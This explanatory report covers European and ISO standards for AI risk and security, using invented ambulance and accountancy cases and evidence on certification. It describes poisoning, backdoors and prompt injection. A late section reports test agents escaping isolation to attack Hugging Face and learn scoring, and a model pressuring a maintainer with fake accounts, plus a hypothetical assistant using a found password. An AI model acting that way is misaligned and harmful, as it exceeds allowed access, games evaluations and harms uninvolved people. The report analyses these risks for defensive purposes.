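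The law leaves a company less freedom than the four treatment options in ISO/IEC 27005. If the company could feasibly fix a weakness in the design, it can't just warn about it in the manual instead. Insurance is still sensible for the company, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a caller.

Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it does not cover a shortage of ambulances. For the risks it covers, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable" and doesn't name anyone to decide, so in practice the provider decides first.

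### prEN 18228, from criteria to overall residual risk

The draft standard prEN 18228 is meant to show providers how to make that judgement. The copy published by iTeh Standards shows that CEN and CENELEC took the definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and the definition of risk management from a guide for people who write medical device standards. A maker of heart monitors would find most of the draft familiar, but a bank's risk officer might expect it to cover risks to the bank's objectives. The draft has an annex on ISO 31000, but its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. It covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

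The process starts with a management policy on how the company will set its *risk acceptability criteria*. The company then writes the criteria, using one process for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. Suppose it decides that no single cause may seriously delay an urgent call more than once in 100,000 calls. (All the figures for this company are invented.) The draft requires the criteria to be objective, and one annex covers the evidence for them. The rate at which human dispatchers make the same mistake would be good evidence here.

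In the analysis step, the company describes the intended purpose and the foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. A dispatcher might accept every suggestion without listening to the call, or callers might learn which words bring an ambulance fastest. The company then traces how harm could come about:

- The *hazard* is a model that learns from records other people can alter.
- In the *risk scenario*, somebody adds false records and the company retrains the model on them.
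- The *hazardous situation* is a caller with a heart attack who is eighth in the queue.
- The *harm* is death or lasting injury.

Separating these steps is useful because the company can intervene at each one. It can check the records, compare the retrained model with the old one, or make sure a dispatcher hears every call.

The company estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with its criteria. It tests the system, possibly in real conditions with people who have given informed consent. It then applies risk controls in order of preference, verifies them, and evaluates the remaining risk.

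The overall residual risk needs its own evaluation because small risks add up. Suppose the company finds 40 separate causes of serious delay, and each exactly meets the limit of one in 100,000 calls. An ambulance service that takes 200,000 calls a year can expect two delays from each cause, or 80 in total. If the company's overall limit for a service of that size is 20 a year, the product fails even though each cause meets its own limit.

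An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. The total might be within the limit while callers who use a text relay service wait ten times as often as everyone else. The draft's annex on fundamental rights includes a part on acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. For this product, the company would need a limit for each vulnerable group as well as one for all callers.

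The resulting criteria look a little like the risk tolerances of the accountancy firm, but they answer a different question.

| | Risk appetite | Acceptability criteria in prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the loss | The organisation | People whom the AI system affects |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Reason to accept it | The organisation hopes to gain something | The product is suitable for its purpose, given the state of the art |
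| Use of insurance | Can share the loss | Doesn't prevent the harm |
| Scope for change | Leaders may take more risk when they see a good opportunity | The provider needs objective grounds |

The company needs both a risk appetite and acceptability criteria. The theft of its model weights might ruin it without delaying any ambulances, so it can judge that risk mainly by its appetite. The poisoned records might cost it very little, so it has to judge that risk by the acceptability criteria.

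ISO 14971, the medical device standard, has a clause that lets a manufacturer weigh a medical benefit against a residual risk that fails its criteria. The AI draft has no clause heading for this, though a provider could still consider benefits when it sets its criteria. The provider would need to do so carefully, because a system that gets ambulances to most callers faster can still harm a group that waits longer.

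### prEN 18282, clause by clause

The company still has to find out how an attacker could cause those delays. A companion draft, prEN 18282 (CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), supports Article 15(5), the paragraph on deliberate attacks. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves servers and networks to existing standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes it as mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market, but other providers can use it.

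After a general clause on linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures, the draft follows this order:

| Clause | The provider's task | Example for the ambulance software |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Circumstances | Describe the context, the assets and the conditions of use | One dispatcher covers the night shift and relies on the model's list |
| 7. Vulnerabilities | Identify weaknesses specific to AI | The company retrains monthly on records that its customers send |
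| 8. Threats | Identify attacks that could exploit them | A customer's former employee alters the records |
| 9. Relevant risks | Decide which risks matter, and link their acceptance to the system's other risk controls | Delayed ambulances matter even if only one district is affected |
| 10. Measures | Choose and carry out defences | Compare each retrained model with the last one, district by district |
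| 11. Testing | Test for each type of attack, and repeat the tests at set points in the life cycle | Plant false records in a copy of the data and see whether anyone notices |
| 12. Documentation | Record all of the above and write instructions for use | Tell dispatchers when to ignore the list |

The draft has a binding annex on AI-specific assets, so the provider can't choose freely which assets to consider. Another annex recommends organisational controls, including management systems for AI and information security, but it is only informative. A provider could therefore follow the standard without an ISO/IEC 42001 or 27001 certificate.

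The draft has only about two pages on deciding which risks matter and about twelve on measures. Those twelve pages are essentially an expansion of one sentence in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. That sentence names five kinds of problem and five things to do about them, and clause 10 of the draft has a heading for almost every combination.

| Category | What might happen to the ambulance software |
|---|---|
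| Data poisoning | Somebody adds false call records, so the model ranks one district too low |
| Model poisoning | The company builds on a free speech model that contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A caller plays a sound that makes the software mishear the address |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider recovers details of earlier callers' illnesses |
| Model flaws | Somebody exploits an existing fault, such as a tendency to rank very long calls last |

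For each category, the draft has headings for measures to *prevent*, *detect*, *respond to*, *resolve* and *control* attacks. The company could prevent some data poisoning by accepting records only from verified accounts, and detect other cases by looking for sudden changes in how the model ranks a district. It could respond by going back to last month's model, and resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining. CEN and CENELEC define a *control* narrowly, as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. A rule that no call waits more than four minutes without a human check would be a control, because it limits the consequences even if nobody has noticed the poisoning.

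The grid fits older attacks better than newer ones. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models is about a page long and has no subheadings. The draft may therefore be less useful to the accountancy firm's supplier, whose worst problem is a malicious PDF, than to a company that makes cameras for reading road signs.

CEN and CENELEC accept that some AI-specific risk will always remain, so they aim for an "appropriate" level of security in line with the state of the art, not a guarantee against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility seems unavoidable in a field where published defences keep failing, but the quality of the standard will depend partly on who reads those justifications.

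### Where the two drafts meet

The provider uses the security draft to identify AI-specific weaknesses, threats and risks, then considers them in its overall process for managing the system's risks. The draft does not set up its own risk management system, and prEN 18228 is the intended standard for the overall process. A poisoned data set, for example, would be one risk scenario in that process, and the provider would judge it against the same criteria as an accidental fault.

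Someone has to translate between the two, because they measure different things. The security draft takes its definition of cybersecurity risk, the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, from another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. A note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". The draft also contains the AI Act's definition of risk, which is based on harm and its severity, and the draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and rights.

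Suppose an attack takes the ranking software offline for 20 minutes on a Saturday night, and the company refunds the ambulance service €300. This is one of the company's smallest losses of the year, but it may be the incident that harms callers most. If the security team scores the incident first and passes on only the "significant" ones, the people responsible for safety might never hear of it. The company should therefore tell them about every plausible attack that could affect a caller, whatever it would cost the company.

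CEN and CENELEC are also planning an overview of the AI Act standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will explain the standards' key terms and how they fit together, but will contain no guidance or requirements. A provider will probably have to work out alone how to turn a security score into a safety estimate. The safety draft relies on another unfinished draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, for some of its requirements.

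### Do criteria a company writes for itself constrain it?

One company that sells call-ranking software might accept a serious delay in one call out of 100,000, while another accepts one in 10,000. Both could conform to prEN 18228, because it requires objective criteria but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An ambulance service comparing the two products might see the same declaration of conformity on both.

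Buscemi and colleagues explain that a provider demonstrates conformity either through its own internal control or through a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For most of the uses in Annex III, including emergency calls, the Act provides for internal control, so nobody outside the provider has to approve its criteria before the product goes on sale.

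The criteria still constrain the provider to some extent. A company that writes down its limit before testing can't quietly change it afterwards, and the authorities can ask for the file after an accident. The provider must also consider the *state of the art*, which the draft defines as developed technical capability based on consolidated findings, not necessarily the latest research. If competing products achieve a rate of one delay in 100,000, a company will struggle to defend a rate of one in 10,000.

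This comparison is much weaker for attacks than for accidents. Ambulance services can count delays and compare products, but no one knows how often future attacks will succeed. If the generally accepted defences against prompt injection fail regularly, a provider's product can match the state of the art and still often fail to stop these attacks.

There are good reasons to leave the limits open. The same law covers emergency calls, job applications and border control, and Buscemi and colleagues note that many of its provisions must be interpreted for each system's use and environment. Limits are even harder to set for rights, because few people would want a committee to publish an acceptable rate of unlawful discrimination, even though it can discuss one for delayed ambulances. In a reply to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that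 putting fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for those who write the standards.

Consumer and worker groups, by contrast, have pressed for strong protections. In CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC says its work on another AI Act standard advocated clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that the trade union confederation ETUC commented on an earlier version of the risk management draft and wants strong safeguards for workers. Neither organisation asks for a particular number in these publications, but it is hard to see how a consumer could rely on a requirement if each company decides what satisfies it.

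Medical device standards suggest a way to combine the two. ISO 14971 leaves acceptable levels of risk to the manufacturer, but manufacturers also follow standards for particular kinds of equipment, which set numerical limits. For parts suitable for direct contact with the heart, for example, IEC 60601-1 limits the current that may leak to a patient in normal use to 0.01 milliamps. A general process is much easier to defend when other standards set limits for the hazards that engineers understand well. AI has few such standards. The security draft is meant to include objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. But that clause shares a page with several others, so it can hardly contain detailed thresholds for every attack.

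Fixed limits would also raise the question of who sets them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how private bodies write these standards. According to the Ombudsman, the group had commissioned a legal paper arguing that the process must follow rule-of-law principles, especially transparency and the right to participate. In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

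That review covers the text of a standard, not the criteria each company writes under it. An unelected committee may be poorly placed to decide how many ambulances can be late, but a company selling the product is probably worse placed. Until there are limits for particular fields, it would help if providers had to show customers their acceptability criteria. An ambulance service could then see that one product's limit is ten times looser than another's and ask the provider why.

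### The enquiries and the new dates

Public comments were one chance to tighten the drafts, but by early December 2026 CEN and CENELEC had not announced the result of either enquiry. Germany had stopped taking comments on prEN 18228 only a few weeks earlier. In October, every AI Act standard except one was still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

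If the enquiry result is positive, the temporary fast-track rule allows CEN-CENELEC to leave the comments for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication. The first edition could therefore lack firmer acceptability criteria even if commenters persuade the committee that they are needed. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the accelerated procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters of the procedure answer that providers urgently need a text and that the enquiry keeps the process open.

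The only finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A provider that follows it can show that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, but must still show separately that its product's risks are acceptable and that the product resists attack.

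The standards are late enough to have changed the law. The Commission asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The EU has since amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", partly because of the missing standards. These are the dates that matter for the two drafts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act began to apply |
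| 30 March 2027 | Planned publication of prEN 18228, as listed in June 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III apply, including emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I cover, such as lifts |

If prEN 18228 appears on time and takes as long as EN 18286 to gain legal effect, providers will be able to use it as a harmonised standard from about the end of June 2027. The ambulance software company would then have five months to rework its risk file before its duties begin. Waiting for the standard would be unwise because harmonised standards are voluntary, and the duties in Article 9 will apply in December 2027 whether or not it is ready.

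### The Cyber Resilience Act

The company may be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III rules. If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Act and meets its essential requirements, the system is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The declaration of conformity has to show that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider must deal with accuracy and robustness separately.

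The Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover software that customers use only over the internet, so the ambulance company's obligations under the Act may depend on whether it installs anything on its customers' computers.

Standards for this law have moved faster. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November 2026 as the first standard's publication date. CEN and CENELEC report that there are now two, EN 40000-1-1 on terminology and EN 40000-1-2 on security principles, product risk management and life-cycle activities. Both cover connected products in general, so an AI provider would still need something like prEN 18282 to deal with poisoned data.

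The Cyber Resilience Act also contains something close to a fixed limit. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. For ordinary software, this usually means installing the available patches before release, but it is much less clear what it means for a product built on a language model. If regulators count the tendency to follow hidden instructions as such a vulnerability, hardly any assistant could go on sale, but if they don't, the limit will miss one of the most important weaknesses in these products. Regulators could sensibly judge the whole product by whether a fooled model can do any damage, which again makes the model's access rights more important than its behaviour.

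### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The ambulance company probably adapted its language model from one made by a large AI company. The AI Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models. The most capable of them may carry *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the products built on them. Their providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply.

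The Code deals with risk acceptance more directly than the two drafts. For each systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons, the provider defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. It decides in advance which tiers are acceptable and leaves a safety margin. It has to determine whether the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead with developing or releasing the model. If it isn't, the provider has to take steps to make it so, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

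Providers still write their own tiers, so the objection to self-written criteria applies here too. But they must send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Someone outside the company therefore sees the criteria, which the ambulance company's internal control does not guarantee.

The provider sets a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including outsiders and its own staff. It protects the model's weights against them until it publishes or deletes the weights. This is mostly protection against theft, because a thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The safeguards must also withstand attempts to get round them, including jailbreaks. Naming the attackers makes the goal easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" security, because a tester can, for example, imitate a dishonest employee.

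The Code also covers who makes these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider has to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture so that these people take a balanced approach to risk. The report adds a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities, because it identifies this as the area most in need of clarification. In a company of eight people, one person may well hold several of these responsibilities, but the person responsible for the launch date shouldn't also provide the assurance.

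Signing the Code doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Signing also doesn't settle whether the model is safe for the ambulance company to use. The developer may be right that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, but the model could still put a caller with a heart attack eighth in the queue.

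## Do these standards make AI systems more secure, and what do they leave out?

Suppose the accountancy firm does everything described so far and earns an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. There is little evidence on whether this makes its clients' tax records less likely to leak, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary computer systems rather than AI.

### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

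Comparing incident rates at companies that follow a standard with rates at companies that don't would probably mislead, because company size affects both adherence and incidents. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) questioned 521 businesses and 273 charities in 2025. Among large businesses, 24% said they adhered to ISO/IEC 27001, against 16% of medium-sized ones. Leaving out phishing, 74% of very large businesses reported an incident, against 62% of medium-sized ones. Even a standard that did nothing for security would therefore seem to go with more incidents.

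A second problem is timing, because organisations harmed by an incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to a set of five basic controls by their next interview. If a company is hacked in March and adopts a standard in June, a survey in December will record that it has a standard and was hacked, even though the hack came first.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this problem with Israeli data in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory government survey, with an 81% response rate, that asked firms about 20 security precautions and about attacks in the past year. In a simple comparison, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

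To get round this, they used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how many precautions a firm takes and affects incidents only by changing those precautions. The variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government security directive from June 2017, at least 18 months before the incidents. They could apply it only to the 993 firms that knew of the directive. After this correction and adjustments for factors such as size and industry, more precautions meant fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

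The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Firms that had fully implemented the directive used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had to handle an attack. The others used 14.7, and 49% had to handle one. If the 1.1 extra precautions explained the whole seven-point gap, each would account for about six points before any adjustment for the type of firm, which is a lot for one precaution. The directive is over 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant. Vigilant firms probably also do useful things that aren't among the 20 items, and if so, this calculation overstates the effect of the listed precautions. But the survey also counted attempted attacks, and vigilant firms may notice more of them, which would hide some of the benefit.

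None of this tests ISO/IEC 27001 itself. A thesis by Pandey tries to do so by comparing certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. But every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the comparison can't show whether certification makes a breach less likely unless we also know what share of similar organisations are certified. The thesis is more useful on which controls matter, and it picks out access control, operations security and supplier relations. Gandal and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard, which found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security at Norwegian electricity grid operators.

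A better-designed study, Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, looked at a different scheme, in which US hospitals formally attested to meeting government criteria for electronic health records, including protection of the data. It matched these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how breaches changed over time in the two groups. The hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Their accidental internal breaches rose in the short term and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

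This pattern is believable because new procedures can confuse staff before they help, and a dishonest employee may know the procedures well. Whether certification seems to work therefore depends on which breaches researchers count and how long they wait before counting them.

Other studies measure investors' reactions to certification or survey the people who implemented the standard. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports that share prices reacted positively to 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification, while *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) reports a negative reaction. Investors' opinions would be weak evidence about breaches even if they agreed. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 respondents about their motives for implementing ISO/IEC 27001 and the effects they had experienced, but managers who have worked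 to get a certificate are not neutral judges of its benefits.

### Certified and breached

Equifax, a US credit reporting company, held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2017 when attackers stole the personal data of more than 147 million people. According to Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, employees had failed to patch a known weakness, although the standard covers that task. Subsidiaries had also relied on the certificate instead of doing proper security reviews of their own.

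This breach shows how a certificate can do harm. If a customer of the accountancy firm's AI supplier skips its own checks because of the certificate, it has one fewer control. A single breach is not enough to estimate how often certified companies are breached.

Danylak and colleagues argue that certification works only when employees adopt its rules in their daily work. They asked 437 people to imagine working at a certified cloud company where a colleague shares a password to save time. Participants who saw a serious security threat were more afraid, and the fear made them more willing to follow the rules. Telling them that the company might lose customers made them less willing. The experiment measured intentions in an invented scenario, so it can't show what people do at work. Still, many companies get certified because customers ask for it, and the findings give them some reason to explain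 the rules to staff differently.

Breaches at certified organisations have led South Korea to reform its national certification scheme, ISMS-P, which is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. The government announced the reforms on 10 April 2026, and the law firm Shin & Kim says the breaches exposed a gap between "paper compliance and actual security". Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches* reports that the government had already announced on 29 December that companies would lose their certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people.

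Revoking certificates gives companies a reason to care about security, but it will also make the scheme harder to evaluate. If breached companies lose their certificates, the companies that remain certified will look safe even if certification prevented no breaches. Researchers will therefore need to record which companies were certified on the day of each attack.

All of these difficulties apply to ISO/IEC 42001, along with some new ones. The standard dates from 2023, so few organisations can have completed a full three-year certificate. Its controls also include little about attackers, so a study might find no effect on attacks even if the standard achieves its main purpose. Incident counts may also miss a prompt injection that changes one tax return without anyone noticing.

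### An audit that found 136 concerns

Because outcomes are hard to measure, some researchers examine the documents instead. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three of them line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI.

Five researchers read each document separately and looked for any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They agreed closely on what counted. Four outside experts then checked a sample, mostly of the concerns rated most serious, and their objections led the team to drop 12, leaving 136.

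Many of the concerns are about vague wording. The UK toolkit recommends mapping data flows but doesn't require it. The NIST material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and to "regular tracking" without saying how often. But NIST deliberately leaves users to set the limits, so some of these concerns are objections to having a general framework at all.

The researchers scored each concern by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 4, a method with the weaknesses of any scale that multiplies rankings. They then calculated four measures of their own:

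| Measure | NIST framework | ALTAI | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Risk Severity Index: the average score, out of 20 | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score: each type of cause's share of the total risk, averaged | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index: how far concerns expose a system to attack | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage: serious concerns left "unaddressed" | 69% | 75% | 80% |

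The last three measures have misleading names. Shares of a total always add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many types of cause there are. The average is 0.25 with four types and 0.33 with three, so ALTAI's root cause score is higher only because its concerns fall under three types.

For each type of concern, the attack index multiplies the type's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds up the results. Squaring each type's share of the concerns and adding up the squares reproduces all three published scores, so the index measures how concentrated the concerns are. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are of one type, processes that the document doesn't fully define. A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result.

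The paper defines its gap percentage as the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. They didn't check how many known attacks each document deals with, yet the abstract states that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The researchers' counts also don't match the reported percentages. They work out to 63% for NIST, 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the toolkit. A later passage puts the NIST figure at 56.41%, and one table swaps the NIST and ALTAI counts.

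One of the three documents is about AI risk in general, one is about data protection and one is about trustworthiness. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the documents fail at their original purpose, but they warn that organisations use them as security guides anyway. That warning is fair, and the list of vague phrases would help anyone revising the texts. However, a data protection toolkit unsurprisingly makes a poor security standard, and an earlier audit by Stevens and colleagues found 148 issues in three ordinary digital security standards. The accountancy firm should follow the advice to add a real security standard and ignore the scores.

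### The gaps ENISA named in 2023

A shorter list of gaps has held up better. In their 2023 report for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues wrote that existing standards seemed not to cover tracing the origin of data and AI components or measuring properties such as robustness, both of which matter for AI. They also found no standards for the skills and tools of the people who assess whether AI systems comply with the law. Standards bodies have had more than three years since then to address these gaps.

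The standards have made the most progress on tracing what goes into an AI system, through the data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and the asset inventory in ETSI's EN 304 223. A buyer can now cite a published standard when asking a supplier where its training data came from, but if another company trained the underlying model, the supplier may still not know.

Progress on robustness has been slower, and ISO's statistical standard and the European robustness standard are both unfinished. A supplier can follow a recognised method for testing an image classifier, but the buyer of an AI agent still has to decide what counts as a good result.

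Assessors remain a weak point. For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets providers check their own systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society on what AI security needs most. Specifications for top-level red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. Several of the report's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits, as the report discloses. The ranking still fits the rest of the evidence, since the leaders would have little reason to ask for specifications that already existed and worked.

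The gap between certifying an organisation and checking its product also remains. The European drafts prEN 18228 and prEN 18282 could close much of it, but neither is finished as of December 2026.

### When the agent is the attacker

Bezombes and colleagues warned that some gaps would become visible only as AI advanced. In July 2026, one did.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

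In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model was no less likely to attack.

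In neither case had an outsider poisoned the data or hidden an instruction in a document, so the incidents fall outside several of the texts discussed so far. The draft prEN 18282 concerns attacks by malicious third parties. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out damage that an agent does without an attacker. Besides its complaint about insiders and accidents, IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, says that the standard's scope excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems. It also says that the standard covers threats that worry the owner of an AI system, not threats from that system to other people.

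To foresee the July incidents, an assessment would have needed entries like these:

| Part of the assessment | What it would have had to contain |
|---|---|
| Source of risk | The agent itself, trying to do well at its task, with no attacker behind it |
| Assets | Computers and accounts that belong to strangers, as well as the tester's own |
| Vulnerabilities | A way out of the test environment, and a way for agents to pass messages to one another |
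| Event | Hundreds of agents find the same route and use it together |
| Consequence | Harm to people who never agreed to take part in a test |
| Controls | A network that blocks every outside address except approved ones, logins that work only inside the test, an alarm for unexpected connections, and a person on duty who can stop the run |

The second row is probably the hardest to think of. An assessor who lists assets normally lists what the organisation owns or depends on, and Hugging Face's servers would appear on OpenAI's list only if somebody asked what the agents could reach. The number of agents matters too. A tester who estimates that one agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and then runs 1,200 of them independently, has about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can talk, one success may be enough for all of them. (The 0.1% is an invented figure.)

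The institute's replay also affects the choice of controls. If a model attacks even when it has information that the target is a real person, then an instruction such as "do not touch outside systems" is a weak control, and the network has to enforce the rule. The same reasoning favored permissions over filters in the case of the malicious PDF. But a test with no internet access can't show what an agent would do on the internet. Testers could build copies of real websites, or ask site owners for permission to use the real ones.

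#### The reply from ISO/IEC 27005

A defender of the standards can answer that nothing in them prevented anyone from writing that table. ISO/IEC 27005 accepts technical sources of risk as well as human ones, and "our agents attack a stranger" is a good starting point for its event-based approach. On this view, 27090 and prEN 18282 are supplements on particular attacks, and an organisation that reads only those two is misusing them.

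The reply is correct about the process, and a company couldn't reasonably blame the standard for its own short list of events. But a process that allows for any risk doesn't prompt anyone to think of a particular one. People use catalogues because they forget things, and a catalogue that covers only outside attackers makes other sources of risk easier to forget. An agent is also hard to classify. It isn't human, and an assessor who thinks of technical sources as parts that break may overlook an agent that is working well, as the agents in July were.

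Experts also knew of the idea. Those consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the study of "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, fifth for cost-effectiveness, and a risk management framework for agents fourth. The report appeared in July, the month of the incidents. According to OpenAI, five of its agents ran commands on the company's own research computers that month. The attack on Hugging Face went further than the experts' description, but somebody who had worked through how a self-attack might happen would probably have thought of an attack like that one too.

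The accountancy firm's assistant is unlikely to break into another company, but the firm should still consider what it might do when something blocks its work. Suppose the assistant can't open a file it needs for a tax return, and an old email in its folder contains a partner's password. It might use the password to finish the return. This could happen without a malicious outsider or a careless employee doing anything that day, and the firm's log would show a valid login. The firm can reduce this risk by searching the assistant's folders for passwords and by requiring a second proof of identity for partners' accounts.

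### Four years to write a standard

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the standard came out in October 2026. According to ISO27001security, an ISO standard normally takes three years or more to prepare, agree and release. While this one was being developed, people went from asking chatbots questions to giving agents access to their email. The July incidents happened about three months before it was published.

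The slow process doesn't explain everything the standard lacks, since the committee managed to include prompt injection. Careless employees, dishonest insiders and power failures were familiar long before 2022, so if a standard barely covers them, the reason is the scope its committee chose. ISO27001security similarly notes that people had predicted at least some of the newer risks when the project began.

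There is a good case for developing standards slowly. The same critic, who compares ISO's procedures to a sausage machine, concedes that standardising anything in a field that changes daily is extremely difficult. Agreement among many countries and companies makes a text more widely acceptable, and later editions keep what worked and drop what didn't. The best standards become stable platforms that whole markets rely on. Auditors also need stable requirements. If the requirements changed every month, a certificate issued in January would mean little by June, and small suppliers would have to spend their security budgets on keeping up with the changes.

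Users seem to want standards that are published quickly and stay stable. At NIST's workshop in January 2026, one of the main themes was the stability of the Cyber AI Profile over time, even though the Profile was still a preliminary draft. The European fast-track procedure speeds up publication, at the risk of a weaker first edition.

A more promising answer is to divide the material by how fast it goes out of date. The rule that a named person must accept the remaining risk will be as sound in ten years as it is now, and so will the advice to limit what a manipulated model can access. Both belong in a standard that takes four years to develop. A list of current attacks belongs somewhere like MITRE's ATLAS, which has monthly releases. Much of ISO/IEC 27090 is such a list, yet its committee may not revise it for years.

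For this to work, the standard, which changes slowly, has to refer readers to a catalogue of attacks that is updated more often. It could require an organisation to check the current catalogue at set intervals, record which release it used and explain what it did about the new entries. An auditor could verify all of that without knowing about the latest attack. This would not have been enough in July, though, unless the catalogue also included things that agents do when nobody is attacking them.
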